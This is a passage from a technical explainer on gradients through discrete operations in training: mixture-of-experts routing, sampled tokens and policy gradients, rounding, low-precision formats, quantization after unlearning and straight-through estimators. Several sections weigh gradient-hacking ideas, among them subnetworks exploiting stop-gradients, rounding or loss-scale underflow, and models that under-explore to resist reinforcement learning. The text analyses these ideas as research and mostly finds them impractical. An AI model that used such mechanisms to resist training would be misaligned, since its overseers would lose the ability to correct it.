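Many of the largest open models now use this method. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that relies mainly on the bias, plus a very small balance penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps both the bias and the penalty in a successor with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses the bias to select experts but not to compute their gates. Its developers found that routing could become unstable late in training, so they gradually shrank the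 bias updates to zero after an initial period. They also penalised very large router outputs, because the sigmoid that produces the gates saturates at such values and its gradient nearly vanishes.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) combines the bias with random noise and drops the batch-level penalty. Noise on every expert's score could cause large arbitrary changes in the selection, so the method applies it only to the highest-scoring candidates. Experts that would otherwise narrowly miss selection then run occasionally, which lets the router compare them with the ones it usually selects.

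*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) surveys the routing of recent open models. GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6 use the bias, while Kimi K3 recomputes it at each step from the previous batch's router scores. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an exception and uses only a balance penalty. Hernanz also notes that without such a penalty, the router receives gradient only through the gates of the selected experts.

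The bias can lag behind the router's scores. Hernanz trained small models with Muon, an optimizer now commonly used to train large models. The router of the first mixture-of-experts layer soon scored some experts higher than others by a similar amount for every token, and the bias took hundreds of steps to cancel that difference. Meanwhile, the busiest expert received on average four to seven times its fair share of tokens.

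Some developers prevent gradient descent from changing the selection rule. The first few mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4 use hash routing, in which a predefined function of the token's identity determines which experts process the token. No loss can change that assignment. According to Hernanz, the developers of MiMo-V2.6 froze the router during reinforcement learning after the busiest expert in one layer had reached 16 times its fair share. In both cases the experts themselves can still learn, so fixing the selection rule does not by itself make the model's behaviour resist training.

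### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Another way to train a discrete choice is to replace it with a smooth approximation during training. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, do this for random choices. They start from a known method of drawing option *i* with probability π*ᵢ*: add independent noise *g*ᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each log π*ᵢ*, and take the argmax of the sums. All the randomness is in the noise, which does not depend on the parameters, so argmax is the only obstacle to a derivative. They then replace argmax with a softmax at a temperature τ:

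*y*ᵢ = exp((log π*ᵢ* + *g*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log π*ⱼ* + *g*ⱼ)/τ)

The result is a set of positive weights that sum to 1. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one option, and at a high temperature it spreads more evenly across the options.

Applying this softmax without noise to the scores *s*₁ = 0.2 and *s*₂ = 0.1 shows the effect of the temperature. At τ = 1, the first weight is 0.525 and its derivative with respect to *s*₁ is 0.25. At τ = 0.1, the weight is 0.73 and the derivative is about 2. At τ = 0.01, the weight is 0.99995, which is almost a hard choice, and the derivative has fallen to 0.005. If the scores were equal at that temperature, the derivative would be 25. As the softmax approaches argmax, the derivative approaches zero except close to a tie, where it becomes very large.

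At a low temperature, most draws of the noisy scores land far from a tie and contribute almost no gradient, while a few contribute a great deal, so the gradient estimates vary widely. A higher temperature reduces this variation, but the network then trains on blends of options, which it will not use after training. Jang, Gu and Poole usually started at a high temperature and lowered it during training without reaching zero. They also describe a straight-through version that uses argmax in the forward pass and the softmax in the backward pass.

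### Sampled tokens and the policy gradient

Language models usually train first on existing text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The text supplies every token, so the model makes no discrete choices at this stage. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a program or another model gives each one a reward. To write a response, the software draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats.

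In 2021, Leo Gao described this step as a stop-gradient already part of training, which a subnetwork might exploit for protection. The step does block one path, because the network reads the sampled token as a fixed input and no gradient flows back through it to the probabilities it was drawn from. If a designer trained the model only to predict what comes after its own sampled tokens, that loss would give no gradient to the earlier choice of those tokens.

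Reinforcement learning doesn't need this path. Write π(*a*) for the probability that the network assigns to response *a*, *r*(*a*) for the reward and θ for any parameter. Training aims to raise the average reward:

J = Σ π(*a*)·*r*(*a*)

The sum runs over all possible responses. The reward for a given response is a fixed number, so only the probabilities depend on θ:

∂J/∂θ = Σ *r*(*a*)·∂π(*a*)/∂θ

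We cannot evaluate this sum directly, because there are far too many responses. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∂log π(*a*)/∂θ = (1/π(*a*))·∂π(*a*)/∂θ, and substituting this gives

∂J/∂θ = Σ π(*a*)·*r*(*a*)·∂log π(*a*)/∂θ

Each term is now weighted by π(*a*), so the sum is an average over responses sampled from the model. The software can estimate it by sampling some responses, multiplying each one's reward by the derivative of its log-probability, and averaging. This is the policy gradient estimator, also called REINFORCE or the score-function estimator.

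The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log π(*a*) = Σ log π(*a*ₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

Every term is a smooth function of the network's output at that position, so ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient with respect to the parameters. A parameter receives a gradient this way if it affects the probability of any token in the response. The reward for the whole response multiplies every term, so even the first token's probability can rise or fall because of something that happened much later. The derivation doesn't require differentiating the reward or the sampling step.

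The zero derivative through a drawn token is consistent with a non-zero policy gradient. Suppose the software chooses between tokens A and B by drawing a random number *v* between 0 and 1 and picking A if *v* is less than *p*. With *v* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5 it picks A, and a slightly different *p* gives the same result. The derivative is zero for nearly every individual draw. But over all values of *v*, the share of draws that pick A is *p*, so it rises as *p* rises. Averaging the derivatives of single draws misses this change, because all of it happens at the jumps, where *p* crosses *v* and the choice switches between A and B. The policy gradient captures the change by differentiating the probabilities.

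The same estimator can train a router. Shazeer and colleagues contrast their soft gates with an earlier system that used on-off gates and a REINFORCE-style method. In the two-expert network, suppose the software draws an expert at random with the softmax probabilities 0.525 and 0.475. The first expert gives a loss of 2 and the second a loss of 0, so the average loss is 1.05. Its derivative is 0.499 with respect to *s*₁ and −0.499 with respect to *s*₂, so gradient descent shifts probability towards the second expert. Training can now change the scores, which it could not do under argmax, even though each draw still runs only one expert and there is no soft gate.

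The drawback is noise, since two draws from the same model can give very different estimates and training needs many draws to average out the differences. Jang, Gu and Poole compared estimators on a network that generates images of handwritten digits through 20 random choices among ten options. The final test loss was 110.6 with the score-function estimator and 101.5 with Gumbel-softmax. However, Gumbel-softmax needs a differentiable reward, which a program that checks whether an answer is correct does not provide.

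### Rare actions

Although the policy gradient reaches the parameters behind a token, it can be very small. Consider an action that the model takes with probability *p*, where the action earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0. The average reward is J = *p*. Let *z* be the action's logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. For a softmax, the derivative of *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), so

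∂J/∂*z* = *p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 the gradient is 0.25. At *p* = 0.001 it is about 0.001. Supervised training on the same action maximises log *p* instead, and its gradient is

∂log *p*/∂*z* = 1 − *p*

which is 0.999 at *p* = 0.001. The policy gradient is the supervised gradient multiplied by *p*. A draw that contains the action gives an update of 1 − *p*, as a supervised example would, but such draws occur only a fraction *p* of the time. All the others earn no reward and give no update.

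| Probability of the action | Policy gradient on its logit | Supervised gradient on its logit | Chance that 64 draws all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 53% |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 | 94% |

If only this logit changes and the learning rate is 0.1, supervised training raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 80 steps. Reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 steps, even with the exact average gradient and no sampling noise. The probability hardly moves for most of those steps, then rises faster near the end.

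Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general form for a choice among any number of actions. The gradient on an action's logit is

π(*a*)·(*r*(*a*) − average reward)

With rewards of 1 and 0, this reduces to *p*(1 − *p*). One of their examples has three actions with rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the best action has a probability of 0.002, the average reward is about 4.002, almost a full point below the maximum. The gradient on that action's logit is still only about 0.002, so a small gradient doesn't mean that the model is close to the best behaviour.

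Another of their examples has rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Training quickly leads to the best action from starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but behaves quite differently if the first two are swapped. By the formula above, the second-best action's logit then rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the model takes the second-best action five times as often.

Mei and colleagues also prove that training eventually reaches the best action. Their proof covers models that store a separate logit for every action in every situation, and assumes the exact gradient rather than a sampled estimate. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in reward after *t* steps is at most 1/(*c*²*t*), where *c* is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. This bound is weak when *c* is small. With *c* = 0.001, it falls below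 0.1 only after ten million steps, although the actual shortfall may do so much sooner. Low probability delays learning in this setting but cannot prevent it. A real training run, with limited steps and samples, can end before the best action is ever sampled.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the DeepSeek-V4 developers used for reinforcement learning, draws several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, every difference is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. An action of probability 0.001 appears in less than 1% of groups of eight responses. If only that action would change the reward, the rewards within each of the other groups are equal. Backpropagation still computes the derivatives of the log-probabilities for those groups, but the training code multiplies them by zero. Engineers try to keep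 responses varied by raising the sampling temperature or adding a bonus for randomness to the training objective.

The language models that Jang and colleagues trained to under-explore resisted reinforcement learning because it depends on sampled outputs. Under-exploring changed the data they were trained on and required no blocked derivative. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good performance quickly restored the suppressed abilities, which would not have happened if the models' parameters had been immune to training.

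## Rounding, quantized weights and low-precision arithmetic

Nearly every large training run involves rounding, because engineers store numbers with few digits to save memory and time. Like argmax, rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so using it in the forward pass makes the true derivative zero. In the backward pass, rounding can turn a small gradient into zero. Rounding an updated weight for storage can discard the update even if the gradient was correct.

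### The two-parameter network with rounding

With *q*(*b*) = round(*b*), the two-parameter network becomes

output = *a*·*x* + round(*b*)·*x*

Training starts from *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, with the same target of 3 and learning rate of 0.1. Since 0.6 rounds to 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 0.5. The derivative of the loss is −1 with respect to *a* and 0 with respect to *b*, so training changes only *a*. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the output reaches about 2.85 after 18 steps. The network still learns the target, with *a* settling at 2 and the loss at zero, while *b* stays at 0.6.

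Weight decay can still move *b*, and its effect on the output is sudden. Suppose the decay shrinks *b* by a factor of 0.99999 at each step. The output does not respond while *b* is above 0.5, which it reaches after

*t* = ln(0.6/0.5) / 0.00001 ≈ 18,200 steps

At that point round(*b*) drops from 1 to 0, the output falls from 3 to 2, and the loss jumps from 0 to 0.5. Gradient descent then raises *a* to 3 and restores the fit.

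If the designer also rounds *a*, neither parameter receives a gradient. The output stays at 2 for 18,200 steps, so an 18,000-step test would show no change in it. The output then drops to 1, and to 0 after about 69,300 steps, when *a* also falls below 0.5.

### Staircase functions

Rounding to whole numbers discards most of the information in *b*. A finer grid keeps more of it. For a step size Δ, the staircase function is

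*s*(*u*) = Δ·round(*u*/Δ)

Rounding *u* to the nearest multiple of Δ changes it by at most Δ/2. With Δ = 0.01, for example, 0.6037 becomes 0.60. The derivative of the rounded value with respect to *u* is zero except at the points where the value jumps from one multiple to the next.

With *q*(*b*) = *s*(*b*) and Δ = 0.01, the two-parameter network starts with an output of 1.6 and *a* settles at 2.4, as with a stop-gradient. Unlike with a stop-gradient, raising *b* by hand from 0.6 to 0.601 does not change the output, though raising it to 0.7 raises the output by 0.1. The function is flat over small changes in *b* and has a slope of about 1 over larger ones. Under the same weight decay as before, *s*(*b*) at first drops by one stair about every 1,700 steps. Each drop lowers the output by 0.01, and gradient descent then raises *a* to restore the fit well before the next drop.

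Leo Gao was interested in staircases because a malicious subnetwork would depend on other parts of the model to prepare its training data, and those parts would have to pass their results forward without themselves changing. A staircase supplied by the designer can do this. A later section discusses whether ordinary layers can learn one.

### Number formats

The numbers in a computer form a staircase too. A floating-point format stores a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. Three formats are common in training:

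| Format | Bits | Smallest positive number | Gap between neighbouring values near 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (FP32) | 32 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00000006 |
| Half precision (FP16) | 16 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0005 |
| bfloat16 (BF16) | 16 | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.004 |

FP16 is the more precise of the two 16-bit formats, but it cannot represent very small numbers. BF16 covers almost the same range as FP32 with far fewer digits. As a result, the main risk in FP16 is that small gradients become zero, while the main risk in BF16 is that small updates are rounded away.

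### Gradients that underflow

Underflow occurs when a result is too close to zero for the format and the hardware stores it as zero. In FP16 a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0, so the parameter receives no update from it. As with a stop-gradient, the reported derivative is zero even though the true one is not, but here no programmer chose to block the gradient.

Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, found that about 5% of the weight gradients in a Mandarin speech-recognition model were too small for FP16. An object detector they trained diverged in FP16, but multiplying its gradients by 8 was enough to match FP32 accuracy.

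This remedy is called loss scaling. The training code multiplies the loss by a constant *S* before the backward pass, and by the chain rule every gradient becomes *S* times as large. With *S* = 1,024, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent. The code then divides the gradients by *S* before updating the weights, so the scaling does not change the size of the update.

The scale *S* cannot be arbitrarily large, because FP16 also has a largest finite value, 65,504. A scaled gradient above it becomes infinite, and the usual response is to skip that update. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes how modern software adjusts *S* automatically, raising it after a number of steps without an overflow and lowering it immediately when one occurs.

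Scaling doesn't always prevent every gradient from underflowing. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer underflowed without scaling, and over a third still did at a scale of 65,536. According to the textbook, BF16 avoids the problem because it has the same exponent range as FP32.

Underflow usually affects parameters that matter little, because a tiny gradient means that a small change in the parameter hardly changes the loss. But the backward pass multiplies derivatives one at a time, and an intermediate product can underflow even if the final one would not. Consider the chain of three weights from the section on stop-gradients, now with *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 10,000 and *w*₃ = 0.0001. The output is 1. If the error *e* is 0.0001, the backward pass first computes

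∂L/∂*h*₂ = *e*·*w*₃ = 10⁻⁸

FP16 stores this as 0, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ receive no gradient. The true derivative for *w*₁ is *e*·*w*₃·*w*₂·*x* = 0.0001, which FP16 can represent. Here ordinary layers pass a value forward but no derivative back, only because of their weight values.

However, the block fails if the error exceeds about 0.0003 or if the loss is scaled by 1,024. The last weight *w*₃ also receives a gradient of *e*·*h*₂ = 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1, a single step would change *w*₃ by 0.1 and the output by 1,000.

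### Updates too small to store

A correct, non-zero gradient can also fail to change a weight. A BF16 number has eight significant binary digits, so the gap between a weight *w* and the next representable value is between |*w*|/256 and |*w*|/128. If the optimizer's update is smaller than half that gap, rounding to the nearest value leaves the weight unchanged.

When Adam fine-tunes a network at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a typical update to a weight is 10⁻⁴. BF16 values between 1/32 and 1/16 are 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, apart. The update is less than half that gap, so a weight in this range rounds back to its old value. The gaps are wider for larger weights, so rounding discards this update for every weight larger than 1/32.

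Rounding can stop training completely, even in the plain two-parameter network. Suppose we store *a* and *b* in BF16 and lower the learning rate to 0.001. Both derivatives are about −1.4, so both updates are about 0.0014. An increase must exceed 0.002 in *b* or 0.004 in *a* to survive rounding, so neither parameter changes. Every later step produces the same updates, which are rounded away again. The output stays at 1.6, although both parameters affect it and neither derivative is zero.

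The standard remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32. The optimizer updates this copy, and the network computes with a rounded version of it. In the example, the master copy of each parameter has risen by 0.0042 after three steps, and both rounded values have moved. When Narang and colleagues trained the Mandarin model without a master copy, its accuracy was 80% worse in relative terms than with FP32 training, which it matched when they kept one.

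Stochastic rounding also works and needs no second copy. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average result correct. An update of 0.0014 to *b* would move it up by a full gap of 0.0039 about 36% of the time. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that stochastic rounding brings the results of training with BF16 weights close to those of FP32.

Some training code still omits these remedies. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 open codebases for models that control robots from camera images and instructions. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in BF16 without a master copy. Five of the nine mainly trained small add-on modules. In those modules, an update as large as the learning rate survives rounding, but Singh did not measure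 smaller updates. When Singh trained one of the robot-control models, SmolVLA, with all its trainable weights in BF16 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, between 79% and 99% of the weights did not change in each step measured. With an FP32 master copy, at most 0.2% stayed the same.

The robots' success rates show how much of the training was lost:

| Model and learning rate | Success with the codebase's BF16 recipe | Success with an FP32 copy |
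|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁴ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The lower learning rates left even the models with an FP32 copy undertrained. For SmolVLA at the default rate, letting the robot plan its next movements more often reduced the difference to 4.2 points. It was hard to tell from the training loss that a model would fail. In the last row, the loss fell to 0.25 for the model without the copy, which almost always failed, and to 0.19 for the model with it, which usually succeeded.

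Singh observes that weight decay disappears in the same way when the code applies it as a separate multiplication. Multiplying a weight by 0.99999 changes it by far less than 1/512 of its size, so rounding restores the old value. In the network with *q*(*b*) = round(*b*), rounding in the forward pass already removes the gradient. If the code also stored *b* in BF16, the decay would disappear too, and *b* would never reach 0.5.

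Most networks stall less completely than the two-parameter one because they contain many weights close to zero, where the grid is finer. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes 40 steps of BF16 training on a language model with 500 million parameters. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 93% of the weights were bit-for-bit identical afterwards, and no weight larger than 0.003 had moved. The model had still moved about half as far as it did with a master copy. At a tenth of that learning rate, 99% of the weights were identical and the model moved a tenth as far.

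Lowering the learning rate therefore slows training in two ways, by shrinking the updates and by reducing the share that survive rounding. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, model the share of effective updates as proportional to the learning rate η, which makes the expected improvement in the loss per step proportional to η² instead of η. They use this to explain why the best learning rate depends on the number of trainable layers differently in BF16 than in FP32.

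The designer causes this kind of stall by choosing the number format and leaving out the higher-precision master copy of the weights. Random weights of the same magnitudes would stall just as much.

### Rounded copies in reinforcement learning

A master copy prevents updates from being lost, but it does not make them take effect immediately. In reinforcement learning for language models, the optimizer usually keeps FP32 weights, while separate software generates responses from a BF16 copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured how much of the BF16 copy changes at each step. In models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. The updates accumulated in the master copy until they were large enough to cross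 a rounding boundary.

In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) estimate that the model generating the responses lags 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer. To isolate the effect, they applied one optimizer step on 64 logic puzzles. A copy in FP32 improved from 17% correct to 84%, while the BF16 copy stayed at 19% over three successive steps.

Researchers replaced ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding or a similar unbiased method, and computed the training loss on the same rounded copy that generated the responses. Of 25 matched pairs of runs, this approach scored more than one point higher than ordinary rounding in 18, about the same in six and lower in one. On most tasks ordinary rounding only delayed learning, but on one set of puzzles its accuracy peaked at 57% and then fell to 33%. If the learning rate decays towards zero, the last updates may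 never move a weight across a rounding boundary, in which case the BF16 copy stops changing while the master copy continues to change.

### Whether a model could exploit rounding

These stalls are unintended, but people who study gradient hacking have asked whether a model could cause one deliberately. Leo Gao suggested in 2021 that a model might make a gradient round to zero while still passing a few bits of information forward. Gao also suggested that it might produce very large gradients in one place, forcing the loss scale down so that small gradients elsewhere underflow. Ngo's *Gradient hacking* lists rounding errors among the implementation details a model might exploit, but calls this "pretty fiddly". Neither gave a working example, and nobody appears to have demonstrated one since.

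The three-weight chain above illustrates the first suggestion and its weakness. For the second, suppose again that a gradient of 10⁻⁸ has to underflow. The scale *S* must be no more than 2, since at *S* = 4 the scaled gradient would round to 6 × 10⁻⁸ rather than to zero. To keep *S* from rising to 4, another gradient must repeatedly exceed about 16,000, because the software raises the scale again after a run of steps without overflow. Training would change the parameters that produce this large gradient unless something protected them too. The method also wouldn't work in BF16 training, which doesn't use loss scaling.

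In a BF16 model without a master copy, a weight can be protected more simply, by making it large. For example, if two successive weights are both 0.01, an update of 10⁻⁴ can change either one. Multiplying the first by 100 and dividing the second by 100 leaves their product, and so the output, the same. The first weight is now 1 and no longer responds to such updates. But the second is now 0.0001, so one update can double it and the output, which makes the network's behaviour easier to change than before.

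Several results show that computer arithmetic differs from real arithmetic enough to matter. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) proves that floating-point networks can represent arbitrary outputs together with arbitrary gradients, as computed by automatic differentiation, whereas in exact arithmetic the outputs and gradients constrain each other. The proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training could find them or that they would last.

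In an experiment closer to the suggestion, OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) used networks made only of linear layers. In exact arithmetic such a network can compute only a linear function, but rounding makes it slightly nonlinear. Using evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and need no derivatives, the researchers found weights that used this nonlinearity to solve problems no linear function can solve. Nobody tested whether the networks resisted training.

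Numerical errors can also make a network look more robust than it is. To test an image classifier, researchers often use gradients to search for small changes to an image that cause a mistake. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (Yu and Xu, 2023) traces many failures of this search to underflow and rounding in the computed gradients, rather than to any defence the classifiers had learned.

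### Quantization after unlearning

Rounding can also undo successful training. Developers use unlearning to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or copyrighted text. They also quantize models before deployment, often to 4 bits per weight, which leaves at most 16 different values in each group of weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantizing a model after unlearning can bring the removed knowledge back.

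In one of their tests, a language model had to forget the Harry Potter novels. They gave it the beginning of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the book, with 100 for a perfect match. The unlearning method in this example raises the model's loss on the novels while keeping its predictions on related text close to the original model's:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
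|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The retrained model did not gain any recall from quantization, so the knowledge in the unlearned model must have survived in its weights.

Zhang and colleagues use the same staircase as above, with a step size that depends on the number of bits *N* and the largest weight in a group:

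Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N* − 1)

If the largest weight is 200, the step between quantized values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Unlearning methods use low learning rates to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so they change each weight only slightly. A change survives quantization only if it moves the weight across a rounding boundary. For weights spread evenly over the grid, a change of 0.1 crosses a boundary about 6% of the time at 8 bits and 0.4% of the time at 4 bits. Most weights therefore round to the same values they would have had without unlearning.

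Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with methods that try to preserve their other abilities kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The memorization scores in their main results give similar averages, about 23% and 86%, if we compare the quantized models with the quantized original. If we compare them with the full-precision original instead, the second average is about 62%, because quantization also damages the original's recall. Most of the removed knowledge returned on either comparison. Two quantization methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors gave nearly the same results.

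Later work confirms the effect but finds that its size varies by method. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a smaller increase on news articles, from about 13% of the original knowledge to about 54%. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised one memorization score from 0 to 71 for a method called SimNPO, but lowered the scores on all four measures for another method, RMU.

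The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. In the Harry Potter example, this reduced the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. But the method was sensitive to its settings. When they combined it with a different unlearning method, the model's score on a test of factual knowledge fell to zero.

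In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones at a higher learning rate. They merged the two sets before quantizing, so the same rounding still applied to the changes. On the novels, one combination scored 58.1 for preserving the model's useful knowledge at 4 bits, compared with 50.2 for ordinary unlearning.

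In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) compared seven unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Quantizing to 8 bits did little harm, but quantizing to 4 bits restored forgotten content, and no method combined strong forgetting, high usefulness and robustness to quantization. They propose including the 4-bit rounding in unlearning, with a straight-through estimator to carry the gradient past it.

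## Straight-through estimators

A straight-through estimator usually removes a network's resistance to training, because it replaces the zero derivative of rounding, argmax or a hard threshold with a non-zero one. Two common designs still leave some parameters without a gradient. Clipped estimators pass no gradient to values outside a chosen range, and in vector-quantized autoencoders the codebook, a learned list of vectors, gets no gradient from the main loss.

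### The formula and its history

For a piecewise-constant function *q*, programmers usually write the estimator as

*u* + sg(*q*(*u*) − *u*)

This generalizes the rounding formula from JAX's tutorial, with the terms in a different order. The value is *q*(*u*) and the reported derivative is 1. The software copies each component of the gradient from *q*(*u*) to the matching component of *u*, so the two must have the same number of components, as Ramapuram and Webb (2019) point out in *Improving Discrete Latent Representations With Differentiable Approximation Bridges*.

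The idea is older than Hinton's 2012 lecture. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the perceptron, a single-layer network from the 1950s whose learning rule treats a hard threshold as if it were the identity function. Hinton extended this to networks with several layers. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville) named the estimator and warned that it is biased, meaning its average differs from the gradient of the average loss. The estimator has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but the paper found no such guarantee for deeper networks.

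Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) tested the straight-through estimator on a digit classifier in which 2,000 on-off gates, about a tenth of them on at a time, selected which hidden units to use. The straight-through estimator gave a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven methods they compared. An unbiased REINFORCE-type estimator gave 1.89%.

### The two-parameter network with a straight-through estimator

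With a straight-through estimator around the rounding, the two-parameter network becomes

output = *a*·*x* + (*b* + sg(round(*b*) − *b*))·*x*

The starting values, target and learning rate are the same as under plain rounding, so the output is again 2 and the loss 0.5. The straight-through estimator gives a derivative of −1 for both parameters, so both rise by 0.1.

*a* and *b* also receive equal updates at every later step, so *a* − *b* stays at 0.4 and the output is always *b* + 0.4 + round(*b*). No point on this line gives zero loss, because the output would have to be 3. If round(*b*) is 1, that requires *b* = 1.6, which rounds to 2. If round(*b*) is 2, it requires *b* = 0.6, which rounds to 1.

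| Step | *a* | *b* | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.700 | 2.100 | 0.405 |
| 21 | 1.891 | 1.491 | 2.891 | 0.006 |
| 22 | 1.902 | 1.502 | 3.902 | 0.406 |
| 23 | 1.811 | 1.411 | 2.811 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 1.910 | 1.510 | 3.910 | 0.414 |

At step 22, *b* crosses 1.5 and its rounded value jumps to 2. The output is now too high, so the next update pushes *b* back below 1.5. Then *b* climbs again, and the cycle repeats every seven or eight steps.

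A smaller learning rate narrows the oscillation of *b*, but the output still switches between about 2.9 and 3.9. With very small steps, the output is near 2.9 for nine steps out of ten, so its average is 3 and the average loss is about 0.045. If the learning rate decays to zero, the output ends near one of the two values.

With plain rounding, training *a* alone brought the loss to zero, so making *b* trainable worsened the fit on this task. Freezing *b* at any point during the oscillation would let further training of *a* bring the loss to zero.

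The estimator helps more clearly when the designer rounds both parameters. Under plain rounding, gradient descent could not change the output from 2. With straight-through estimators on both, *a* reaches 1.5 after five steps and rounds to 2, while *b* reaches 1.1 and rounds to 1. The output is then 3, so the loss is zero and training stops. The estimators have removed both the network's behavioural resistance and its parameters' immunity.

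The same method can train a hard choice. In the two-expert network, let *p* be the softmax probabilities of the scores and replace the argmax with

*p* + sg(choice − *p*)

where the choice is a list with 1 for the selected expert and 0 for the other. The first expert still supplies the whole output of 1, but the derivatives of the loss are now 0.998 for *s*₁ and −0.998 for *s*₂. A single step at a learning rate of 0.1 brings *s*₁ to 0.100 and *s*₂ to 0.200, so the network switches to the second expert and outputs 3. The scores have become trainable. The unselected expert's own value still receives no gradient, and the software has to run both experts to compute the gradient for the scores.

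### Quantization-aware training

Straight-through estimators are most common in quantization-aware training, which trains a network with the rounding it will have when engineers deploy it. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, describe its most widely used algorithm. The training code stores a real-valued weight *u*, computes the output with the quantized weight *Q*(*u*), and applies the resulting gradient *g* to the stored weight:

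*u* (new) = *u* − η·*g*(*Q*(*u*))

In the two-parameter network, *b* is such a stored weight. Like the FP32 master copy in low-precision training, it accumulates updates that are too small to change the quantized weight. Khan and Sohel's proposal to include 4-bit rounding in unlearning relies on this accumulation. Changes that do not survive the rounding do not change the loss, so the gradient keeps moving the stored weights.

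*BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015) applied the method with the coarsest possible grid. The networks used only the signs of the weights, so every weight was +1 or −1 in both the forward and the backward pass. After each update, the training code clipped the stored weights to between −1 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network with binary weights misclassified 9.90% of the test images. The same network with ordinary weights and no regularization misclassified 10.64%. On handwritten digits the error rates were almost equal, at 1.29% and 1.30%.

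Binary weights did not reduce accuracy in these tests, and Courbariaux and colleagues think the rounding acted as useful noise. They also trained a version that chose each sign at random, with probabilities that depended on the stored weight. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.27%, but it used real-valued weights at test time.

In the digit classifier trained without random signs, some stored weights were still close to zero at the end of training. Courbariaux and colleagues describe them as "hesitating between -1 and 1", which resembles the behaviour of *b* around 1.5. A weight near a rounding boundary can keep switching between two quantized values if neither suits the rest of the network.

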